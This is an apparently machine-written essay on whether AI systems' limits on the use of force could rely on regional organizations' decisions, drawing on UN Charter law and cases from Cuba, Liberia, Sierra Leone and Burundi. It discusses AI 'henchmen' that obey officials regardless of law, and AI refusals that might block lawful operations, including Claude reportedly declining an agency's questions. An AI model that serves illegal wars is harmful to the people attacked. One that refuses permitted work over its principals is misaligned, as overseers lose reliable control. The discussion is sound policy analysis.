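# Regional Organizations as Authorities for AI Limits on the Use of Force

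## Why an AI system's limits on force might depend on a regional organization

A regional organization is a group of states, from one part of the world or joined by a security treaty, that can make decisions collectively. The African Union, the Arab League, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) and NATO have all made decisions about military force, though lawyers disagree on whether NATO, a military alliance, is a regional organization under the UN Charter. Governments have begun to use AI systems for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and some legal scholars propose building these systems to refuse to help with illegal acts.

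An AI system meant to refuse help with an illegal war needs a way to determine which wars are illegal. The government that runs the system (the deploying state) will usually say that its own war is legal. The UN Security Council has the legal power to decide, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Regional organizations operate at a level between a single state and the Security Council, and the question is whether an AI system could follow their judgments.

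### The ban on force, and the veto

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Lawyers generally accept two exceptions. First, a state may defend itself, or help another state defend itself, "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51), provided that the response is necessary and proportionate. It needs no prior permission, but it must report to the Security Council immediately, and the Council can then take over. Second, the Council can authorize force under Chapter VII after finding a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

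Consent works differently. If a government invites foreign troops to fight on its territory, most lawyers would say that the ban on force does not apply, because nobody is using force against that state. But it is often hard to tell who the government is. For example, a president who has fled the capital and the general who drove him out can both sign a letter of invitation.

A UN Security Council resolution on the use of force needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven members voted for a draft deploring the invasion, but Russia cast the only vote against and blocked it. In December 1989, the United States, the United Kingdom and France vetoed a draft deploring the US invasion of Panama. The General Assembly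 can take up a matter after a veto, and 141 states voted there in March 2022 to deplore the invasion of Ukraine, but its resolutions on the use of force are recommendations.

A veto does not make force lawful, and an AI system that refused all uses of force except self-defence, invited operations and Council-authorized ones would follow the Charter quite well. But almost every state that goes to war claims that its war fits one of those categories, usually self-defence, and a deadlocked Council will not rule on the claim. The system then has to get a ruling from somewhere else, and the nearest source is the legal office of the government giving the order.

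### How far "imminent" can stretch

Self-defence shows why that office is a weak check. Article 51 refers to an armed attack that occurs, but many states accept that a government may also act against an imminent attack. The traditional test for this comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

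In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration argued for adapting the idea of an imminent threat to the capabilities and aims of modern adversaries. A Justice Department white paper on killing US citizens abroad who were senior al-Qaeda leaders leaked to the press in 2013. In it, the department argued that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

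There are serious arguments for each step. Terrorist groups give less visible warning than an army massing tanks at a border, and a government that waits for certainty may act too late. But the test originally required that a threat leave no moment for deliberation, and by the end it did not require that an attack be expected on any particular date. Suppose an engineer in 2000 had built an AI system to assist with force only against an imminent attack, as the government's lawyers defined the term. Once the lawyers changed the definition, every operation would still have passed the system's check, with no change to the software. This could have happened even if the lawyers acted in good faith, since they work for the client whose conduct they are judging and courts rarely correct them on questions of war.

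### Law-following and treaty-following AI

The most developed proposal for AI systems that refuse illegal orders is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). It argues that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work about as well as a human expert, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, above all when they work for a government. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", agents that obey their bosses and care about the law only when breaking it might get the boss into trouble. Fear of prison can deter a human official from breaking the law, but not an AI agent. An aspiring dictator today also needs soldiers and bureaucrats who might not go along, and a workforce of AI henchmen would remove that obstacle. The same reasoning applies to an aggressive war, which requires many planners and analysts.

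*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about whether private companies need law-following AI, since lawsuits might be enough to make them obey the law. Few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human agents.

O'Keefe and colleagues treat the question of who tells an AI agent what the law is as an open problem. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach wildly unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, but concede that many rules binding the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. The law on going to war is a clear example. They also point out that the US president can issue interpretations of law that bind the whole executive branch, a power that in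 practice mostly rests with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. They leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to refuse the president's interpretation. A law-following agent of the US government could therefore end up relying on the executive branch's own legal opinions about the use of force, when those are the opinions that need checking.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies a related idea at the international level. It describes agents that carry out their state's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, such an agent would look for treaty problems, read the relevant provision and, if the text was unclear, consult other law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if that risk exceeded an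 acceptable level, which the treaty could define.

An AI agent that cannot knowingly breach a treaty would mainly help states make credible commitments. Other states cannot easily tell whether a rival's agent broke a treaty on orders or on its own initiative, so they will tend to assume the worst, and even a state that means to keep its word will struggle to prove it. A treaty-following agent would solve that problem if engineers could make its disposition to comply reliable and let other parties verify it, but neither is possible with confidence today. The article also concentrates on new treaties written for AI and leaves older obligations, which would include the Charter, for later work. Requiring such an agent to follow Article 51 would in any case revive the argument about what "imminent" means. The design's arbitral body is more useful here, because it lets someone other than the deploying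 state settle a doubtful case. A regional organization could in principle serve as that body.

### Claude's constitution and the "any lawful use" dispute

Anthropic already trains its Claude models to hold the values and priorities set out in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document mostly relies on judgment rather than fixed rules, but it includes a few hard constraints, one of which forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate societal, military or economic control. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining or using power through a fair process, whether that power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether its holder acts openly.

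These questions work well for judging a coup but less well for an invasion, because an elected government that attacks its neighbour after an open debate in parliament could answer most of them satisfactorily. The document also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company acknowledges that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it, and a model built for a defence ministry might be one of them.

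Anthropic's limits on military use became the subject of a public fight in 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei added that the company had never objected to particular military operations and that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon.

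The first exception protects Americans from their own government, and the second concerns how a weapon selects its target. Neither depends on whether a war is legal, so Claude could have helped plan an illegal invasion without violating either. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Even the most public dispute so far about limits on military AI left the government to decide who may start a war and, in practice, left the Department's lawyers to decide what "lawful" means in the contract.

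In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes, and the company sued over both. The results so far are split:

- On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation".
- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, the California case turned on a statute about an "adversary" compromising a system, while the Washington case turned on one that covers "any person".
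- Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought that the court would probably grant it.

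The Department has meanwhile stopped using Anthropic's products, as a spokesperson confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Regional organizations have no role in the two scholarly proposals, Claude's constitution or the Pentagon's contract terms, and no other developer or government is known to have built or required an AI system whose refusals depend on a regional vote. The idea is untested, so the evidence for and against it has to come from how regional organizations have behaved when the use of force was being considered.

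### Would any army accept it?

The obvious objection is that armed forces will not buy a system that might refuse an order. The D.C. Circuit ruling gives this objection legal weight. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible operation would break its terms of use. (Anthropic's assertion is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company never objected to particular operations.) The Department feared that people could die if the model refused requests in the middle of an operation, and the judges found this fear reasonable.

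The court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk without requiring any bad intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. On that reasoning, an American supplier that trained a model to wait for a regional organization's vote in Addis Ababa or Brussels would risk the same designation.

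Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly illegal orders, such as orders to shoot prisoners, but they aren't expected to assess whether the war itself is legal, because international criminal law reserves the crime of aggression for leaders. An AI system that refused to take part in a war it judged illegal would be refusing more than a human soldier has to, so the soldier's duty, though often cited in reply, only partly supports such a refusal.

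A better answer is that a limit on starting wars does not need to operate during combat. The fear of a refusal during active operations persuaded the court, and the workshop participants similarly worried that an autonomous weapon might wrongly decline to fire on a lawful target while allies depended on it. But governments usually decide to intervene abroad days or weeks ahead, so the lock could apply to planning and deployment without restricting troops already in the field. A regional decision is normally public and dated, so a commander could know in advance what the system would do. Any sensible version would also exempt the defence of the state's own territory against an attack already under way, since Article 51 does not require a state to wait for a vote before defending itself.

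Tying an AI system's limits on force to a regional organization addresses unpredictability, but it doesn't restrain a government that wants no limits. Such a government can drop its supplier, as the Pentagon has shown. The realistic customers are states that want to bind themselves because they want their neighbours to believe their promise and expect the same promise in return. No one knows how many such states there are, and the great powers may not be among them.

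### Three rules, and what to ask of each case

A designer who wanted an AI system to use a regional organization's decisions would have to choose how much weight to give them. Suppose a government asks its system to plan strikes across a border.

Under a **permission rule**, the AI system helps with a use of force whenever the regional organization has approved it. This rule is simple and quick to check, but it fails whenever the organization approves an illegal war.

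Under a **condition rule**, the system refuses unless the organization has approved the use of force and a second requirement is met, such as Security Council authorization or the consent of the state where the fighting will happen. An illegal war therefore has to pass two checks. But the system also refuses a legitimate operation if the organization is divided or slow to decide, or if that part of the world has no such organization.

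Under an **evidence rule**, the system weighs the regional decision together with everything else that bears on legality. This comes closest to what a good international lawyer does, but it leaves the final judgment to the AI system, and whoever controls the information the system sees can influence that judgment. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, but they think firm rules make most sense when errors would be very serious, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. All three conditions apply when a government is trying to get its machines to support a war, which is a reason to be wary of the evidence rule despite its legal appeal.

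Which rule does best depends on what regional organizations have done in practice, so the same questions apply to every case:

- **Who decided?** A summit of presidents carries more weight than a secretary-general's press statement, and sometimes the real decision came from a few members acting in the organization's name.
- **By what vote?** A unanimous decision tells an outsider more than a contested one, though less if the members who objected had stayed away.
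- **In what words?** Authorization is a decision by a body with the legal power to permit force that would otherwise be unlawful. Endorsement is political support and leaves the legality where it was. Communiqués often blur the two, perhaps on purpose.
- **Before or after the force began?** An AI system has to decide at the start, so an approval that arrives a week into the bombing is useless to it.
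- **Was the target a member, or had it consented?** A state that joined an organization with powers to intervene has agreed to something in advance. An outsider has not.
- **What did the Security Council do?** It may have authorized the operation, welcomed it in vaguer language, condemned it or failed to act at all. The difference matters because Article 53 of the Charter requires the Council's authorization for enforcement action by regional organizations.

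## What the UN Charter lets regional organizations decide

Chapter VIII of the United Nations Charter (Articles 52 to 54) gives regional organizations a large role in settling disputes but very little authority to decide when force is lawful. Article 103 covers conflicts between the Charter and other treaties.

Article 52 lets states form regional organizations to deal with peace and security, provided the organizations and their activities are consistent with the UN's purposes and principles. Members must try to settle local disputes through these organizations before taking them to the Security Council, though the Council can investigate at any point. The drafters never defined a regional organization. At the founding conference in 1945, Egypt proposed a definition based on geography and shared culture, but the conference rejected it, partly because of doubts that it was broad enough.

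Article 53 lets the Council use regional organizations for enforcement action, and forbids them to take such action without the Council's authorization. (An exception for measures against the enemy states of the Second World War is still in the text but no longer matters.)

Article 54 requires regional organizations to keep the Council fully informed of what they are doing and contemplating for peace and security. Compliance is patchy. *The Security Council and Regional Arrangements* (2024), published by the research group Security Council Report, notes that reports rarely cover plans. The Southern African Development Community sent troops to the Democratic Republic of Congo in December 2023 and had filed no formal report by the following August. An AI system that waited for an Article 54 report before helping would often not get one.

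Under Article 103, a state's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. Neighbouring states therefore can't waive the requirement for Security Council authorization by signing a treaty among themselves. In *The Security Council, International Organizations, and the Use of Force* (2022), Michael Wood and Eran Sthoeger conclude that the requirement applies even to the African Union, whose members agreed by treaty to let it intervene against genocide and other grave crimes.

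### Four questions, in order

A lawyer judging a regional operation would work through four questions and stop at the first one that makes the operation lawful.

1. **Is it force at all?** Economic sanctions are not. ECOWAS, the European Union and the Arab League have all imposed them without asking the Council, and other states have mostly accepted this.
2. **Has the government of the target state validly consented?** If so, the operation is lawful as long as it stays within the terms of the consent.
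3. **Is it collective self-defence under Article 51?** A state must have suffered an armed attack, or face an imminent one on the wider view of self-defence. The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that the victim must also ask for help.
4. **Has the Security Council authorized it?** According to De Wet, in *The evolving role of ECOWAS and the SADC in peace-operations*, the authorization has to be explicit and has to come first.

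If the answer to all four is no, the operation is illegal, even if every member of a regional organization voted for it. In *The Forgotten Chapter*, Chu cites the legal scholar Dan Sarooshi's point that states gain no additional right to use force by belonging to a regional organization.

A regional vote can still help with the facts behind the second and third questions. Neighbouring governments may know better than anyone which of two rival presidents is the real one, or who fired first across a border. An AI system could reasonably treat a regional organization's vote as evidence on such points, though this gives the organization a much smaller role than a permission rule would.

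### Cuba and the meaning of "enforcement action"

Article 53 requires the Council's authorization only for "enforcement action," so the meaning of that term determines which operations need authorization under the article. The best-known attempt to narrow the term came in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and decided to stop ships from carrying more weapons there.

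In *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'*, Colman (2019) used American and British archives to trace how the legal case developed. In September, before anyone had found the missiles, Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, considered a blockade backed by the Organization of American States (OAS). He thought it could count as enforcement action under Article 53, which would require Security Council authorization that the Soviet Union would veto.

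*Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962), an Office of Legal Counsel memorandum dated 19 October, offered a way round this. It is unsigned, but Chayes's deputy, Leonard Meeker, may have written it. In the memorandum's view, self-defence was a difficult argument without an armed attack, and it would be easier to act in an emergency "on behalf of a regional organization" and promptly ask the organization to ratify the action. This position would be hard to maintain for an assault on Cuba, but the United States could lift a blockade if ratification failed.

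President Kennedy announced the blockade on the evening of 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" to avoid suggesting war. The OAS met the next morning in an emergency session that the United States had requested, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It resolved to "recommend" that its members take all measures, including armed force, to keep Soviet military supplies out of Cuba. Its secretary-general sent the resolution to the UN under Article 54 in *Letter Dated 23 October 1962 from the Secretary-General* (Mora, 1962).

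The State Department's lawyers based their main argument on the word "recommend". Three months earlier, in an advisory opinion on who should pay for UN peacekeepers, the International Court of Justice had held that the UN force in Egypt was not enforcement action. The lawyers inferred that a measure is enforcement action only if an organization orders its members to take it. The OAS had left each member free to choose, so on this view Article 53 did not apply.

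The argument is clever, but it doesn't hold up well. The court had stressed that the peacekeepers would deploy with the consent of the countries concerned, and Cuba had not consented to the quarantine. Security Council Report reads the opinion as defining enforcement action as coercive military measures without the target state's consent, which fits the quarantine whether the OAS ordered it or recommended it. The American reading would also leave Article 53 with almost nothing to forbid. Under the Rio Treaty, the defence pact under which the OAS was acting, no member has to use armed force without its own consent. The OAS could therefore never order force, so on the American reading its military action would never need the Council's authorization.

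American officials had a fallback argument that a regional action was valid unless the UN specifically rejected it. Harlan Cleveland, who ran the State Department's office for international organizations, objected in November that this gave regional groups too much freedom. He warned that the Soviet Union could use the same doctrine to send the Warsaw Pact against an Eastern European state that was trying to break free.

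Most American jurists who published an opinion in the next year or two thought the quarantine was lawful. But Colman found that British government lawyers could not justify stopping third countries' ships. U Thant, the acting UN Secretary-General, told Fidel Castro that he and his colleagues thought the blockade was illegal.

If the US Navy had used an AI system under a permission rule, the system would have refused to plan the quarantine on 20 October and agreed on 23 October. OAS approval would have come just in time, since the quarantine took effect on the 24th, but it would have been a weak check on the president. Kennedy told congressional leaders that he was ready to go ahead with an illegal blockade if the OAS refused, and the historian Barton Bernstein describes the American use of economic aid to win the vote as "deft coercion".

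If a condition rule had also required the Council's authorization or Cuba's consent, the system would have refused throughout. It isn't clear that this would have been better, because the quarantine was the milder of the two military options that Kennedy's advisers were considering, and many historians credit it with leaving time for a settlement. The rule would at least have blocked the other option, an attack on the missile bases. But naval officers would probably have planned the quarantine without the system.

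### Approval after the fact: Liberia and Sierra Leone

The second big dispute is about what counts as authorization. Article 53 does not contain the word "prior", so some lawyers argue that the Council can authorize a regional operation after it has begun, or can do so implicitly by praising the operation or cooperating with it. They usually cite two ECOWAS operations.

ECOWAS began in 1975 as an economic body. In August 1990, during a civil war in Liberia, it created a force called ECOMOG and landed it there the same month, with no Council resolution. Some member governments complained that nobody had properly consulted them and that ECOWAS had no mandate for military action. The Council did not adopt a resolution on the war until November 1992, when it recalled Chapter VIII, imposed an arms embargo and "commended" ECOWAS for its efforts to restore peace in Resolution 788.

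The other legal basis for the operation was consent, which was also doubtful. According to Security Council Report, President Samuel Doe invited ECOWAS in when he controlled only about a third of the country. Chu writes that the recognized government did not consent at all. An AI system under a condition rule would have had to decide within days, in August 1990, whether there was valid consent, a question legal scholars still disagreed about decades later.

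Soldiers overthrew Sierra Leone's president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, in May 1997. ECOWAS foreign ministers agreed the next month to restore him through talks, sanctions and force. On 29 August ECOWAS imposed an embargo and authorized its troops to use all necessary means to enforce it. On 8 October the Council imposed a UN embargo on oil and arms through Resolution 1132 and authorized ECOWAS to stop and inspect ships. But ECOMOG went much further and drove the junta out of the capital in February 1998. The Council commended ECOMOG that April, in Resolution 1162, for its role in restoring peaceful conditions.

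The case for treating such praise as authorization has several parts:

- The International Court of Justice has accepted that the practice of UN bodies can shape what the Charter means, even when the resulting interpretation fits the text badly.
- After the 1993 peace agreement in Liberia, the Council sent observers who were not to use force and left ECOMOG to supervise the military terms. Some scholars infer that the Council must have accepted ECOMOG's enforcement role.
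- A strict rule leaves civilians unprotected whenever the Council does nothing. Defenders of regional action add that several independent governments deciding together are less likely to abuse force than one government acting alone.

De Wet is unconvinced, and her objections seem stronger. The Council's praise for ECOWAS was vague and could have referred only to the peacekeeping that the parties had agreed to. The Council has also explicitly cited Chapter VII whenever it has authorized military intervention since the Cold War. In October 1997, it knew that ECOWAS was prepared to use force to restore Kabbah, but Resolution 1132 authorized only ship inspections. The Council's brief praise six months later is therefore hard to read as approval for taking the capital.

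She also points out that the Council may be silent because its members have considered a crisis and decided against force. A permanent member can normally use its veto to block an authorization. If silence counts as permission, as the doctrine of implied authorization holds, that member could also protect an illegal war by vetoing the resolution that condemned it. Chu notes that collective control can also be weak in practice, since Nigeria and a handful of other states exercised the powers that the Council had delegated to ECOWAS.

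Supporters can reply that the Council's practice might one day change the rule. Security Council Report accepts that this practice is mixed, but argues that it would have to be much clearer and more consistent to displace the ban on force, which states may not set aside by agreement. Clear cases of regional enforcement without authorization or any form of consent are very rare. Even in Sierra Leone, the invitation from Kabbah's government may have been a sufficient legal basis on its own, because almost every state still recognized that government after it had lost control of the country. The argument over later approval nevertheless returned after Kosovo in 1999 and over Resolution 2337 on the Gambia in 2017.

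This dispute matters less for the design of an AI restraint than it does for lawyers. Even if the Council can legalize a war retroactively, a system deciding in August 1990 could only have guessed what the Council would do in November 1992. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a law-following agent might predict how a court would rule, but the Council is a political body whose members trade votes, and its precedents don't bind it. A system that acted on such predictions would also reward governments for striking first and getting approval later, as the 1962 memorandum recommended.

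A later resolution can still change what the system does from then on. After 8 October 1997, a system that followed the Council could have helped ECOMOG inspect cargo bound for Sierra Leone. The resolution did not cover the march on the capital, so the system could have helped with that only if it accepted Kabbah's invitation as valid consent. It would have had to record the date and scope of each authorization, because a note that the Council had "approved" the operation would have permitted help with every part of it.

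### Renaming the operation as self-defence

An organization can also avoid Article 53 by calling its operation collective self-defence, which needs no prior permission. It then only has to report the operation to the Council once it has begun.

NATO has historically denied being a regional organization under Chapter VIII and calls itself a collective self-defence organization. Chu attributes this to a wish to avoid Article 54, which would oblige it to tell the Council about operations its members were only contemplating. But Security Council Report observes that many of NATO's activities since the early 1990s are difficult to describe as self-defence. The Council has at times seemed to treat NATO as a regional organization, for instance when NATO enforced a no-fly zone over Bosnia under a resolution that let states act through regional bodies.

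ECOWAS also stretched the idea, to cover some internal conflicts. Its 1981 defence protocol provides for collective defence against external aggression. It does the same for an internal conflict that outsiders have engineered and actively supported, if the conflict is likely to endanger the whole region. Many civil wars could fit that description. The International Court of Justice took a narrower view in the Nicaragua case, holding that supplying rebels with weapons is not in itself an armed attack. A government could therefore satisfy the protocol and still fail the third question in the legal test.

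The United States could have called the 1962 quarantine of Cuba self-defence but decided not to. Chayes later explained that this claim would have suggested that national discretion, not international law, governed the situation. Scholars made the claim instead, among them Myres McDougal in *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense*. If Kennedy's lawyers had adopted it, they would not have needed the OAS vote. An AI system that sorted operations by their official description would then have helped with the quarantine from the first day.

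The system would therefore have to check for itself which state suffered an armed attack, when the attack happened and whether that state asked for help. A regional organization's answers to these questions are useful evidence, but members of a defence pact may be about to join the war and so have an interest in the outcome. A claim based on the OAS resolution of October 1962 would have failed the first question, because the resolution referred to missiles that "may threaten" the continent and did not identify any state that Cuba or the Soviet Union had attacked.

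## The African Union's right to intervene, and Burundi in 2015

The African Union (AU) has a stronger claim than most regional organizations to decide on the use of force against a member, because its members wrote that power into its founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000. Under Article 4(h), the Union may intervene in a member state if its Assembly decides to do so in response to "grave circumstances", which the article limits to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity.

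The AU's predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity, had a rule against interfering in its members' internal affairs. The rule protected newly independent states, but it also gave African leaders a reason to do nothing about Idi Amin's atrocities in Uganda in the 1970s and the Rwandan genocide in 1994. The UN failed in Rwanda too. According to *Intervention pursuant to article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act* (Amvane, 2015), this is why African leaders did not want the AU's new power to intervene to depend on the UN Security Council. When someone asked during the drafting whether the Union could intervene without Security Council authorization, the negotiators dismissed the question, and the Act does not mention such authorization.

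### Who can decide

The power belongs to the Assembly, which consists of the heads of state and government of all the members. It needs at least a two-thirds majority, or 37 of today's 55 members. (Svicevic (2020), in *Re-assessing the (Continued) Need for UN Security Council Authorisation*, puts the minimum at 23 votes, which looks like a mistake.)

The Peace and Security Council (PSC) ranks below the Assembly and consists of fifteen states that the members elect. It can authorize peacekeeping missions itself, but it can only recommend an intervention under Article 4(h), which the Assembly then decides on. The Assembly may delegate its powers to another AU body, so an AI system would also have to check whether the Assembly had done so.

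Article 4(j), by contrast, lets a member state ask the Union to intervene to restore peace. The president of the Comoros requested such an intervention to regain control of the island of Anjouan. In early 2008 the Assembly called on all members able to assist to do so, and African troops retook the island. The AU did not ask the Security Council for authorization and did not need to, since the government had consented.

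In 2003 the AU adopted a protocol that would add a fourth ground to Article 4(h), "a serious threat to legitimate order". Libya had proposed an even wider text covering "unrest or external aggression". Nobody has defined "legitimate order". Some scholars would limit the new ground to coups and similar attacks on elected governments, but Svicevic notes that others have asked whether peaceful protests could count. Under a permission rule, an AI system might help to put down a protest movement because enough presidents had voted to intervene.

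The protocol needs ratification by two-thirds of the members to enter into force. Hannah Birkenkötter's *Does the African Union truly defy the United Nations peace and security regime?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015) counted 28 ratifications in 2014. An AU list from July 2019, cited by Svicevic, shows 30, seven too few. More states may have ratified since, but in mid-2026 the treaty table in the African Union's *Constitutive Act, OAU Charters & Rules of Procedure* still gave no date for the protocol's entry into force.

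Governments sometimes cite the protocol anyway. In a memorandum circulated by its UN ambassador, Burundi accused Rwanda of violating another clause of the protocol (Shingiro, 2016, *Letter dated 4 February 2016 from the Permanent Representative of Burundi*). An AI system that relied on government statements to determine the law would have treated that clause as binding.

### Consent given in advance

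The main argument for Article 4(h) is that the members have already agreed to it. Kevin Jon Heller makes this case in *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI*, published by Opinio Juris. (UHI is unilateral humanitarian intervention, the use of force to stop atrocities without the target state's consent or the Security Council's permission.) A state that ratifies the UN Charter accepts in Articles 24 and 25 that the Security Council may authorize force on its territory. Heller considers such force legally consensual even if the government of the day objects. He argues that a state that ratifies the Constitutive Act gives the AU Assembly the same kind of consent. No member entered a reservation to Article 4(h).

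If Heller is right, the Charter's limits on regional organizations may not apply. An intervention that a state consented to by treaty would not be enforcement action under Article 53, and there would be no conflict between treaties for Article 103 to resolve. The argument therefore depends on whether a state's consent to the treaty still counts when its government objects to an intervention years later.

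One objection is that the ban on force is a peremptory rule, which states cannot set aside by treaty. For example, two states could not validly agree that one may conquer the other. Amvane replies that the ban protects a state against force directed at its territory or independence, and that force used with the state's consent does not violate it. He adds that the ban is peremptory because it was already part of customary law before 1945, but that the requirement of Security Council authorization in Article 53 is not peremptory.

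This second point doesn't help much, because Article 103 gives Article 53 priority either way. Amvane accepts that the AU must in principle ask the Security Council first and must obey an express refusal. He would let the AU act alone only if the Council is deadlocked while the crimes are taking place. His position is much narrower than Heller's. It is also a little odd if ratification amounts to consent, since an operation the state had consented to would not need a deadlock to justify it.

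In Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022), the international lawyer Dire Tladi favours reading the exceptions to the ban on force narrowly, but suggests that once the African Union's Assembly has properly authorized an intervention, lawyers could presume the Security Council's endorsement unless the Council decides otherwise. Practice has already changed the UN Charter's voting rules in a similar way. The text suggests that a permanent member's abstention should block a resolution, but states have long accepted that it does not.

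Tladi admits that his approach would need consistent practice that states accept, and that the new rule would have to be peremptory. He is not certain that the law has reached that point. The African Union has not yet intervened under Article 4(h), so very little practice supports his approach. It is also open to the same abuse of the veto as implied authorization, though the required two-thirds vote in the Assembly would make that abuse harder.

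Tladi also mentions a chapter by Olivier Corten and Vaios Koutroulis, who suggest that Article 4(h) does not quite mean what many of its supporters claim.

The objection that consent must be specific and revocable seems to me the most damaging to the argument from ratification.

In 2005 the International Court of Justice held, in a case between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, that a state can withdraw its consent to foreign troops without any particular formality. Svicevic sets out two views that build on this principle. Eliav Lieblich thinks that consent to a future intervention is unlawful on its face. De Wet would accept advance consent only if the government confirms it just before the intervention.

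Svicevic recognizes that if the AU has to ask for confirmation, a government that is committing the crimes will refuse. The AU will then need the Security Council after all, which Article 4(h) was supposed to change. This is a good reason to want a rule that doesn't require confirmation, but it doesn't show that the law already contains such a rule.

The AU has not relied on advance consent alone. In a 2005 plan for its standby force, it promised to seek Security Council authorization for enforcement action. In a common position on UN reform the same year, it said the Council could give approval "after the fact" in urgent cases, but it still assumed that approval was necessary.

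### The December decision on Burundi

The AU came closest to using Article 4(h) in Burundi. President Pierre Nkurunziza's decision to seek a third term in 2015 led to mass protests, a failed coup and a violent crackdown. On 11 December armed groups attacked military sites in the capital, Bujumbura. *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis* (International Crisis Group, 2016) reports that at least 87 people died, some in summary executions.

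The PSC met on 17 December. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2015) sets out four steps:

1. The PSC authorized a mission called MAPROBU, with up to 5,000 soldiers and police, for an initial six months. Its tasks included protecting civilians under imminent threat.
2. It urged Burundi to confirm within 96 hours that it accepted the mission.
3. If Burundi refused, the PSC would recommend that the Assembly use Article 4(h).
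4. It asked the UN Security Council for a supporting resolution under Chapter VII.

The PSC based the mission on its own founding protocol, which provides for preventive deployments and commits members to accept the PSC's decisions. It mentioned Article 4(h) only as a step the Assembly could take later. The PSC cited preliminary findings of killings and torture and warned of a "real risk" of widespread violence, but it did not find that anyone had committed genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

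Suppose a government that planned to contribute troops had asked its AI system on 18 December to prepare a forced entry into Burundi. The system could have found a genuine AU document that authorized a deployment, with a troop limit and a list of tasks. It would have been wrong to treat this as final approval. The PSC could authorize a mission that Burundi accepted, but it could only recommend an intervention against Burundi's will under Article 4(h), which the Assembly had to approve.

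Specialists made a similar mistake. The Institute for Security Studies' *Highlights of PSC decisions in December 2015* reports that the PSC made its decision "under Article 4h". An AI system that relied on expert summaries could have repeated the error even if it had the AU's voting rules exactly right.

Two other documents from that month should have made the system cautious. On 19 December Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, who chaired the AU Commission (the organization's secretariat), wrote that planning for the mission assumed Burundi's consent. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, forwarded her letter to the Security Council in *Letter dated 24 December 2015 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2015). In the *Security Council Press Statement on Situation in Burundi*, the Council's members welcomed the PSC's meeting but did not authorize a force, which a press statement cannot do.

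### The decision not to deploy

Burundi's government rejected MAPROBU as an "invasion and occupation force". In the memorandum that Shingiro circulated, it argued that no force could enter a member state without consent, and denied that genocide or crimes against humanity had taken place. It also complained that the AU had not involved it in the plan, even though Burundi chaired the PSC that month. However, Burundi's representative spoke at the December meeting, according to the communiqué.

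Support among the other members was weak. Crisis Group found that the Commission usually wrote the PSC's communiqués with little input from PSC members. Governments had 24 hours to object to the December text, but an official said only about a third of the delegations had sent it to their capitals. Some ambassadors did not understand what invoking Article 4(h) would mean. The regional standby force was not ready, and a Western diplomat thought it would need at least six months to set up the systems for a mission in Burundi.

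AU officials had intended MAPROBU mainly as a threat to push Nkurunziza into talks. Crisis Group thinks the communiqué may have helped curb the worst abuses by the security forces, but Nkurunziza rejected the mission and the AU did not send it.

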